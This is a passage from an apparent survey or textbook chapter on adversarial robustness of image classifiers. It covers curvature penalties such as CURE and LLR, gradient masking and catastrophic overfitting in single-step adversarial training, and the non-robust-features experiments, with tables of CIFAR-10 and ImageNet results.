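Lower curvature might cause the robustness or merely accompany it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to find out by reducing curvature without training on adversarial images. A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖₂² over random vectors z with standard normal entries. But nearly all random directions are flat, so estimating this average well would take many backward passes. They used a single direction instead, that of the gradient sign step, and penalised

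‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂², with z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂

CURE penalises the squared difference between the gradients at two images a distance h apart. It needs two backward passes, while a strong multi-step attack needs about ten. Although CURE penalises only one direction per image, the estimated sum over all directions also fell, and robust accuracy rose as that sum fell.

The next table compares 20 passes of CURE with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

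| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Gradient masking could have produced such scores, so they tested the wider network with two more attacks. A 100-step attack reduced its accuracy to 41.1 per cent, and SPSA, which searches without using the network's gradient, reduced it to 44.5 per cent. Neither did much better than the original attack, which is good evidence that the robustness is real.

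Networks trained with CURE had a curvature spectrum very similar to that of adversarially trained networks, but their robust accuracy was four to seven percentage points lower. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may also affect derivatives beyond the second, or that better settings might remove the difference.

The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of curvature either. The formula for H contains J twice, so when the logits are linear, the curvature of the loss grows with the square of their slopes. A network can therefore reduce the CURE penalty partly by making its logits less sensitive to the pixels, which would help against attacks even if the logits were linear.

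### The largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane

Curvature at the image can miss a bend further out, as it does for a confidently classified image. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore measure linearity over the whole budget. Their measure, here called the linearity gap, is the largest difference between the loss and its tangent plane:

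max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|, over all δ within the budget

By the triangle inequality, and without any quadratic approximation, a change δ within the budget can alter the loss by at most |g·δ| plus the linearity gap. Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.2 at an image, the slope can add at most 0.2, and the linearity gap is 0.2. The loss is then at most 0.6 everywhere in the budget, which is under log 2, so no attack succeeds. In practice the linearity gap is found by a search, here 50 gradient steps, which may miss the true maximum, so the result is an estimate of safety rather than a guarantee.

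Qin and colleagues measured this linearity gap while training networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With four or more steps, the gap stayed around 0.1, and the trained networks were about 46 per cent accurate under a strong attack. Going from 4 to 16 steps raised that accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. With one or two steps, the gap was around 10 and accuracy under attack was zero.

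Their method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), adds two terms to the ordinary loss. A short search finds the δ at which the tangent plane fits the loss worst. One term is a multiple of the misfit at this δ and the other is a multiple of |g·δ|, so together they penalise both parts of the bound. They replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + exp u), which has a similar shape but is smooth, because the derivation assumes a smooth loss.

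They also retrained the competing methods with softplus on one network design, using a budget of 8/255. The weak attack takes 20 sign steps. The strong attack targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if it raises any of them above the correct one. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and altered images.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack |
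|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack and third under the strong one, so the ranking of defences in the 2018 and 2019 papers depends partly on the attack. Qin and colleagues also tested the published CURE network, which had 37.57 per cent accuracy under the strong attack. The version they retrained did much better, and they attribute most improvements of this kind to a different learning-rate schedule.

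A deeper network trained with LLR reached 52.81 per cent, which matched the best results of 2019. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, LLR kept 47.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.7 per cent for adversarial training. It used 2 search steps per image instead of 30 and trained in 7 hours instead of 36. The ImageNet accuracies were measured on 1,000 test images with a weaker attack, because the stronger one tries all 1,000 classes in turn and would have taken days. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered the accuracy of adversarial training more than that of LLR, so it would probably not have put adversarial training ahead on ImageNet.

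The advantage vanished at 16/255, where LLR kept 6.1 per cent accuracy and adversarial training 6.3 per cent. LLR also lost much more accuracy on clean images. Qin and colleagues saw what seemed to be parts of other objects laid over the original photographs, and they doubt that a network should have to ignore changes of that size.

### Too linear and not linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear, yet CURE and LLR make networks robust by making the loss more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. The two are compatible because a linear function need not be steep, and because the first claim is about the logits, while CURE and LLR act on the loss.

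A linear function can be steep or gentle. The logistic regression model for 3s and 7s was fragile because the sum of its absolute weights was large compared with its margins. Gentler slopes with the same margins would have helped, but making its logits nonlinear would not necessarily have done so. Goodfellow and colleagues described functions that are both close to linear and steep, a combination that a robust network has to avoid.

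Making the cross-entropy loss more linear also tends to make the logits less steep. Take two networks with exactly linear logits and two classes. In the first, the worst step within the budget lowers the logit gap from 2 to 1. The loss rises by 0.19, but the tangent plane predicts a rise of 0.12, so the misfit is 0.07. In the second, the worst step lowers the logit gap from 10 to −10, and the misfit is about 10. A penalty on the misfit is therefore more than a hundred times as large for the second network, even though both networks have linear logits.

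Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any δ within the budget,

|g·δ| ≤ √(2(linearity gap + e)/p(y))

where p(y) is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the logits as linear. If p(y) is 0.9, the linearity gap is 0.01 and e is negligible, the slope can change the loss by at most 0.15 anywhere in the budget. A small linearity gap therefore implies a small slope, as long as the network classifies the image correctly with reasonable confidence. In line with this, a network trained with two search steps and no explicit slope penalty still reached 44.5 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Including the slope penalty worked better on ImageNet.

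The distilled networks showed that a small slope does not imply low curvature. A network needs both to be robust, and ordinary networks have neither. In the table of attacks on ResNet-18, the slope at each image was steep enough for a single step to reduce accuracy to 38 per cent. The gradient then changed enough along the way for further steps to make the network misclassify nearly all the images it had still classified correctly.

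A robust network's logits must still change quickly somewhere, or they could not separate images that lie fairly close together. These quick changes have to occur outside the budget around each image.

### Higher derivatives, activation functions and training without input gradients

*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) estimates how fast the derivatives of a network's loss with respect to the input grow in size from one order to the next, usually up to the fourth. Penalising the higher derivatives of MNIST networks left their accuracy at about 97.8 per cent and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. This better calibration is not evidence that the networks are robust to attack.

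Poschl's experiments with wrong labels also suggest that flattening can reduce accuracy. When 20 per cent of the training digits had wrong labels, networks with a strong penalty on the first derivative alone reached 89.4 per cent accuracy, while those with a penalty on the second derivative alone reached 95.4 per cent. The two penalties had the same coefficient, but they measure different quantities, so the comparison is only suggestive.

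CURE, LLR and the gradient penalty all differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels during training. Johnson and Rim (2026) avoid this in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. At a given image, a layer of ReLU units turns its input z into z − v(v·z), where v is a vector of length 1 that depends on z, so the layer removes the part of z that lies along v. Johnson and Rim pass the removed part through the remaining layers, leaving out the ReLU units, to get a direction in the space of logits. During training, they add random multiples of these directions to the logits and penalise the network if its predicted label becomes less probable.

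Tests of the method on MNIST used AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks. The L2 budget is a fraction of the image's L2 norm, which is about 9.2.

| Budget | No defence | Johnson and Rim | PGD training, 3 steps | PGD training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

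Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step training up to a budget of 0.02, but at that budget even the undefended network loses less than one percentage point, so there is little robustness to compare. Larger budgets provide better evidence. At those budgets, the method clearly protects the network, though less well than multi-step training, as expected, because the expansion describes the network only close to the original image. The method takes 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 110.5 seconds for 40-step training.

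They also used the matching directions in pixel space to examine attacks on the undefended network. At a budget of 0.10, AutoAttack fooled the network on 28.0 per cent of the digits. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along seven of these directions reduced this to 9.2 per cent, while removing the part along seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4 per cent. The attacks, like the curvature, therefore depended much more on a few directions than on the hundreds of others.

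The choice of activation function also affects robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained networks with smooth activations and varied how sharply the activations bend, as measured by their maximum second derivative. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when this maximum was between 4 and 10, and lower on either side. The pattern was similar for two network sizes and three training methods, though each setting had only one training run.

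They explain the lower end of this range by saying that gently curved activations limit what the network can express. In principle, their activations cannot have this effect, because all the versions of a given shape are rescalings of one another. A network can reproduce a sharper bend exactly by multiplying the weights before the activation and dividing the weights after it by the same number. The effect must therefore come from how training chooses the weights. Their explanation for the upper end relies on the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which they measured in networks without adversarial training. They did not test whether sharper activations also raise the input curvature of robust networks.

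With a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 with the best activation classified 54.79 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 51.37 per cent for ReLU. Its accuracy was slightly higher than the 52.81 per cent that a much larger LLR network achieved in 2019 under a different attack. The ResNet-18 with the best activation classified 87.24 per cent of clean images correctly, so AutoAttack still overturned more than a third of its correct answers.

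## Networks trained on single gradient steps, where the gradient comes to mislead

Training against multi-step attacks is slow. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) tuned a Swin transformer, a large image classifier, for 40 passes through a collection of photographs. Ordinary training took 2.3 hours, and training against seven-step PGD took 13.5. Training on single gradient sign steps, the older method, avoids most of this extra time.

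Goodfellow and colleagues included gradient-sign images in the training of a maxout network for MNIST. The network's error on such images with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. On clean digits, the error of a large maxout network also fell, from 1.14 per cent to an average of 0.78. When the network still misclassified altered digits, its confidence remained high, averaging 81.4 per cent.

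Digits altered to fool the original network fooled the newly trained one 19.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than digits altered with the new network's own gradient. In hindsight this looks like a warning, because an attacker who knows a network's gradient should do better than one who uses another network's.

Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that networks trained on single steps lack robustness to PGD, a multi-step attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) attributes this to the weakness of the single step, which often misses the most harmful changes, so the network never trains on them. This explains why such a network might be less robust than one trained with PGD, but not why its accuracy under PGD can fall to zero while its accuracy under the single step rises.

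### How the loss can be low where the step lands

The objective in single-step training includes the loss at only one corner of the budget, x + ε sign(g). *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore minimise this objective in two ways. It can have a low loss everywhere in the budget, which makes it robust. Or its loss can differ so much from its tangent plane that the step lands on a harmless image while harmful ones remain nearby.

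A sketch in one dimension shows the second case. Let the budget be 8 grey levels, let t be the distance moved along the sign direction, and suppose that the loss there is

h(t) = 0.1 + 0.2t(8 − t)

| Distance t, in grey levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Slope | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Extrapolating the slope at the original image gives a loss of 12.9 at the end of the step, but the actual loss there is 0.1, the same as at the start. In between, at 2, 4 and 6 grey levels, the loss is above 2.3, which guarantees a wrong answer when there are ten classes. Multi-step ascent in steps of two grey levels stops at the peak that the single step passes over.

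Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern in a real network trained on sign steps of 8/255. They measured its accuracy after sign steps of many sizes, and found that it dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. When they stepped the opposite way, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to particular step sizes.

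Each weight update lowers the loss only at the point where the step has just landed. The updates do not directly train the network to weaken the attack because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent does not account for how changing the weights will change the perturbation. The network can still end up in the masked state, since the loss at the landing point is low in that state too. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* relates this to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

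### Gradient masking on ImageNet

A network's gradient is masked if it no longer points to the changes that would fool the network, even though such changes exist. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* shows this in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on images altered by a single gradient step towards the least likely class, with ε up to 16/256. Multi-step attacks could still fool this network, but the images they produce transfer less well between networks, so Kurakin and colleagues expected it to withstand attackers who could not see its weights.

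The next table compares this network, and an Inception ResNet v2 trained the same way, with ordinary versions of both. It gives their error on 10,000 ImageNet images after one step of size ε = 16/256 towards the least likely class. The attacker computes the step from either the network's own gradient or that of an undefended Inception v4.

| Network under attack | Own gradient | Inception v4's gradient |
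|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

As expected, ordinary networks make more errors when attacked with their own gradient than with one borrowed from another network, but the trained networks make more errors with the borrowed gradient. The trained networks' gradients are also less effective against other networks. Steps computed on the trained Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error of 31.1 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for steps computed on the ordinary version. Training therefore weakened the attack itself, in addition to any resistance it gave the network.

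On the ordinary Inception v3, a single gradient step reached about 19 per cent of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. On the network trained with single-step adversarial images, it reached about 7 per cent. The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. Softmax saturation cannot explain these drops, because it would shrink the gradient, and the average gradient was longer in the network trained with adversarial images (0.17 compared with 0.10).

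Plots of the trained network's loss showed sharp curvature close to the image and a different overall shape further away. This suggests an attack that first leaves the distorted region. The attacker moves every pixel up or down at random by a small amount α, computes the gradient at the new image x′, and spends the rest of the budget on a sign step:

x′ + (ε − α) sign(∇ℓ(x′, y))

The random part hardly raises the loss by itself, so the attack uses some of its budget just to get a more useful gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that this clearly strengthens the attack on networks trained with single steps, and that it also helps on ordinary ones.

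The defence in that paper trains on some images perturbed using other networks, whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken those perturbations by distorting its own loss. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see its weights. The competition tested resistance to attacks that transfer between networks, and a network that resists those can still be vulnerable to multi-step ascent on its own gradient.

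*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes the general point that a gradient attack can fail either because the network is robust or because its gradient is uninformative. The failure alone doesn't show which is true, so an evaluator has to try attacks that work around the suspected problem with the gradient, for example by taking more steps, using another network's gradient, or searching without a gradient.

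### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained on single steps often start out robust to multi-step attacks and then suddenly lose that robustness, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked this failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain sign steps of 8/255. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between the 19th and 21st pass through the data. Validation accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45 per cent to 0.5 per cent within one pass.

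Pan then saved the network every 100 batches. The table compares the last healthy version with the next one.

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training step and a PGD perturbation | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy rises because the training step has become almost harmless, so the network is in effect training on clean images. Anyone who watches only clean accuracy and accuracy on the training attack will think training is going well. Even accuracy under a short multi-step attack can be misleading. With three steps of 2/255, it appeared to rise to 86 per cent.

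A warning sign appears shortly before the collapse. Pan measured the cosine between the two attack directions every 50 batches and saw it fall from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Teymourian and colleagues use a similar measure, the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of the training step. It requires almost no extra computation because training already computes nearly all of both gradients. In one run, this cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under single-step and multi-step attacks visibly diverged.

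Images become vulnerable at different times. Of the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16 per cent became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. Images with small logit gaps tended to become vulnerable first. The order was similar in a separately trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### Random starts and aligned gradients

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast Is Better Than Free* that a random start can prevent the collapse. Their method adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to every pixel, takes a sign step of 1.25ε from there, and clips the total change to ε. A pixel that the gradient moves upwards ends at the limit if its noise is above −0.25ε, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it ends between 0.25ε and ε. The average change in the direction of the gradient is therefore about 0.86ε.

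The random start varies the landing point and shortens the step a little, which makes it harder for the network to adapt to one corner of the budget. Most pixels still end at the limit, though, which may be why the protection fails at larger budgets, where the loss can rise and fall more over the length of the step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, act on the gradient instead. They add a penalty to the training loss:

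1 − cos(∇ℓ(x, y), ∇ℓ(x + η, y))

Here η is uniform noise within the budget. The penalty is zero if the gradients at the two images point the same way. Unlike CURE's curvature penalty, it does not depend on the gradients' lengths. In logistic regression the gradient always lies along w, so the cosine is always 1, however much the loss curves.

Even in a single layer of ReLU units, slight noise can change the gradient's direction. Suppose each unit computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels, no two units share a pixel, and all the weights have the same size. In an evenly lit part of a photograph the differences are close to zero, so slight noise decides which units are on. If half are on before the noise and an independent half are on after it, a quarter are on both times, and the cosine between the two gradients is ¼ divided by ½, or 0.5. If the units instead add the two pixels,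 and both pixels are at 0.5, the sum is 1. Noise of 8/255 per pixel changes it by at most 0.063, so the units stay on and the cosine is 1. A network that relies heavily on fine differences can therefore have a gradient that is accurate at the original image but misleading a few grey levels away.

Pan lists benchmark results for ResNet-18-type networks under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. The ± values are standard deviations across runs.

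| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sign step | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% |
| Sign step with random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 21.4 ± 2.2% |
| Sign step with gradient alignment | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% |
| Multi-step | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 21.4 ± 0.2% |
| Multi-step, averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% |

The plain sign step scores above zero because the benchmark uses the version of each network with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which usually dates from before the collapse. The random start helps on average, but its results on CIFAR-10 vary widely from run to run. Gradient alignment gives better results that vary less.

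In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found neither gradient alignment nor random starts reliable at 16/255. All three runs with each method ended at zero accuracy under ten-step PGD, although the networks trained with gradient alignment had earlier reached about 33 per cent.

### Training images whose loss falls after the step

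Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse to "abnormal adversarial examples", training images whose loss goes down after a step meant to raise it. In the sketch above, the loss is the same at the start and end of the step, so the image would be abnormal if the loss ended slightly lower.

Lin proposes a feedback loop in which training on abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary further, and the distortion produces more of them. If that is right, suppressing these examples should prevent the collapse. He found that the number of abnormal examples was closely tied to the onset of the collapse, and that penalizing them could prevent it at 16/255.

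Two results from Teymourian and colleagues weaken the case that abnormal examples are the original cause. In the run where they tracked several warning signs, the share of abnormal examples changed later than the gradient cosines. The examples may therefore result from an existing distortion, although they could still make it worse. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, a network trained with Lin's penalty was only 1.9 per cent accurate under AutoAttack.

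The loss function of You and Lee limits what a network can gain from such examples. If Δz is the change in the logits after the step, they train on

ℓ(x, y) + Δz·(p − e) + ¼‖Δz‖₂²

which is never smaller than the loss at the altered image. A large change in the logits is costly here even if it favours the correct class. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 for the correct one, a change in the logits can lower this expression by at most 0.02. You and Lee report that their loss made several fast methods more robust and smoothed the loss surface. It still uses only the logits at the two ends of the step, so it does not directly penalise a peak between them.

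### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

A backdoored network has learned from doctored training images to respond to a small added pattern, called a trigger. Zhao and colleagues think catastrophic overfitting works similarly. The training step uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. If all the perturbations for "cat" share a pattern, the network can learn to recognize that pattern instead of becoming robust.

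If the shared patterns cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term that favours perturbations that differ from their class average. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random starts at 16/255, final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 34.0 per cent with this term and zero without it. The term lowered accuracy on clean images from 80.8 to 73.3 per cent.

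The result fits the trigger explanation, but more varied perturbations might help for other reasons too. It is also unclear how the term works, because in the published formula it depends on the weights only through the signs of the gradient. Signs have a derivative of zero, so the exact formula would not change the weight updates.

Other measurements fit less well with the idea that the perturbations reveal the class. Before the collapse, perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions, but afterwards the distributions overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because the class patterns make up only a small part of the perturbations. They also found that perturbations within a class resembled each other less under single-step training than under multi-step training.

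They then tried remedies designed for backdoors. One pass of fine-tuning on clean images could bring a collapsed network out of catastrophic overfitting, but the problem tended to return when adversarial training resumed. Collapsed networks also contain a few weights much larger than their layer's average. A penalty on these outliers was a more lasting remedy and kept training stable in all three runs at 16/255, with a final accuracy of 36.2 per cent under ten-step PGD and 15.7 per cent under AutoAttack. An ordinary L2 penalty on all the weights did not prevent the collapse. The difference is good evidence that the outliers matter, whether or not they respond to a trigger.

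### Correcting the length of the step

Teymourian and colleagues trace the collapse to steps of fixed size, which let the network lower its loss at one distance only. They predict that training will stay stable if the step adapts to the curvature of the loss. Along the sign direction, the slope at the start is ‖g‖₁. If g′ is the gradient after a step of size α, the slope there is sign(g)·g′. When the loss is quadratic, its slope changes at a constant rate, so a falling slope reaches zero at

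α / (1 − sign(g)·g′/‖g‖₁)

In the sketch, the slope goes from 1.6 to −1.6, and the formula gives 8/(1 + 1) = 4 grey levels, which is exactly where the peak is.

The training method SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, about five grey levels, and limits the result to twice ε. It estimates the slope ratio from earlier batches, which avoids an extra backward pass. It also uses a random start and draws the step for each pixel value at random between zero and the computed size.

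The correction mattered most on PathMNIST. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, a network trained with SORA was 35.5 per cent accurate, compared with 0.4 per cent after training on plain sign steps. Without the computed step size, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6 to 17.2 per cent. Replacing the random step sizes with the full computed size changed that accuracy by 0.2 points. These results support the explanation's claim about step length more than its claim about variety.

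On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout training, so its correction rarely shortened the step and cannot explain why training stayed stable there. SORA also clips altered images only to the valid pixel range, not to the budget, so some of its strength may come from training on changes larger than the budget allows.

### Weight drift

Pan looks for the cause in how the weights move during training. The training loss depends only on images perturbed by a single gradient step, so some weight changes could destroy robustness while barely affecting the loss. Gradient descent would then do little to reverse them. Pan also expects a running average of the weights to stay robust for longer, because averaging largely cancels random movements.

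In the run with plain sign steps, the averaged weights kept 44 to 46 per cent accuracy under ten-step PGD while the current weights' accuracy collapsed. Pan then followed straight lines from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack along the way. On the lines that ended at collapsed weights, 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness disappeared. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level, so there was no barrier of higher loss between the robust network and the collapsed one.

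The collapse seems to be invisible in the training loss only at its onset. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with random starts at 16/255, accuracy on single-step attacks was 34 per cent for the most robust network and 77 per cent for the network at the end of training. A change that large would presumably show in the loss. Random drift also does not explain why the collapse happened at nearly the same time in three runs. Pan accepts that the drift under plain sign steps has a consistent direction, and that the average eventually follows it.

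Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. It does not work for plain sign-step training because the average drifts too, so Pan combines it with a training method that penalises differences between the logits of clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with them. The runs with resets had an average accuracy of 50.5 per cent under AutoAttack, the same as multi-step training with averaged weights.

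Only one of those four runs triggered a reset, so the evidence for the remedy is thin. That run finished at 50.6 per cent with the threshold at 8 points. With the threshold at 10, the reset came one pass later, when the average was already damaged, and the run finished at 7.9 per cent. A reset at a fixed time, without any warning signal, rescued the run almost as well as the 8-point threshold.

### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

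Single steps work much better when the network starts out robust. Zhao and Bagchi took transformers that others had already trained to resist attacks on ImageNet and adapted them to five smaller collections of images. At 4/255, the Swin transformer trained on plain sign steps was 0.39 percentage points less accurate under ten-step PGD than the one trained on seven-step PGD. At 8/255, the gap was 1.39 points. The single-step training took about a quarter of the time. The differences were similarly small under AutoAttack, which they ran on two of the collections, so masking does not explain the result.

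Random starts and gradient alignment did not improve results here, although Zhao and Bagchi cite gains of more than 7 and 10 points, respectively, in networks trained from scratch. Gradient alignment also lengthened training by 51 per cent.

When Zhao and Bagchi adjusted all the weights, overfitting began to appear at 12/255, and at 16/255 the single-step network was 10 points less robust than the one trained with PGD. When they adjusted only the last layer, they saw no collapse even at 32/255. But at that budget the single-step network was only about half as robust as the PGD-trained one, because one long step is a weak attack even on a network whose gradient is not masked.

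They suggest that adjusting fewer weights makes the network less able to change its features, and so less able to reach the masked state. When only the last layer is trained, the network can reweight the robust features but cannot change how they respond to the pixels. This also fits Pan's account, since the weights can drift in fewer directions.

The low compute figure for this method leaves out the original robust training on ImageNet. The comparison with training from scratch is also indirect, because the network that collapsed at 8/255 in their test was a ResNet-50, not a transformer. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of robust starting weights from that of the architecture.

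## What the steepest direction picks up in the image

The gradient of a network trained on single-step adversarial images can point away from the changes that would fool it. An ordinary network's gradient points toward such changes, but it usually looks like noise when displayed as an image. Slope and curvature explain how a small step along such a pattern can change the classifier's answer, but not why the loss rises fastest along patterns that mean nothing to people rather than along changes that make a cat look more like a dog.

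### Weak evidence spread over many inputs

The patterns may be real evidence about the class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial problem where they are. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input equals y 95 per cent of the time. Each of d further inputs is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak input has the right sign 51 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.06 moves that mean to −0.03y, and the sign of the average is then wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The same shift barely changes the first input, so a classifier that uses only that input is 95 per cent accurate with or without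 the attack.

Many small shifts add up here, as in the εmn argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, but in this problem a classifier has to use the weak inputs to be highly accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's ordinary error rate on this problem is e, its accuracy under the attack is at most 19e. A classifier that is ordinarily 99 per cent accurate is therefore at most 19 per cent accurate under the attack. More data cannot help, because the attack can make the weak inputs of one class look exactly like those of the other.

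### Learning from images with the wrong label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such evidence in real photographs. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes each image, within a set limit, to make y f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust.

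In the artificial problem, the first input has a usefulness of 0.90, which the attack lowers to 0.84. The attack changes the usefulness of the rescaled average of the weak inputs from 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training favors inputs only according to their usefulness without an attack, so it does not favor the first input.

To test whether photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 normally on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a wrong class and took 100 gradient steps that lowered the loss for that class, keeping the image within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original, a typical change of about 2.3 grey levels per value. They then relabelled the altered image with the wrong class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "truck". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with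 their correct labels.

They chose the wrong class in two ways, either at random for each image or always as the next class in the list, so that every dog was labeled "frog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine groups such as dogs, cats and insects.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
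| Altered images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures depend heavily on dogs, which make up 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes.

The last row is the strongest evidence because its visible objects always point to the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible objects would label every dog in the test set a frog. The new CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label to only 16.2 per cent of test images and the correct label to 43.7 per cent. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead. The network that learned from those images gave the shifted label to 65.5 per cent of test images and the correct label to only 5.8 per cent.

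Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain features that help classify ordinary images, and that networks are fragile because they use these features. This counts against explanations based on overfitting, including boundary tilting, because a pattern that only helped one network fit a few awkward training images would not help another network classify new ones.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image x, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of a robust network produced the same activations for it as for x. They gave the altered image x's label and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

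| Training | Clean | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The second row shows that ordinary training can produce a partly robust network if the images are suitable. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not remove this robustness, and the result held when the new network's architecture differed from that of the network used to build the images. The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

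### Objections to the relabelling experiment

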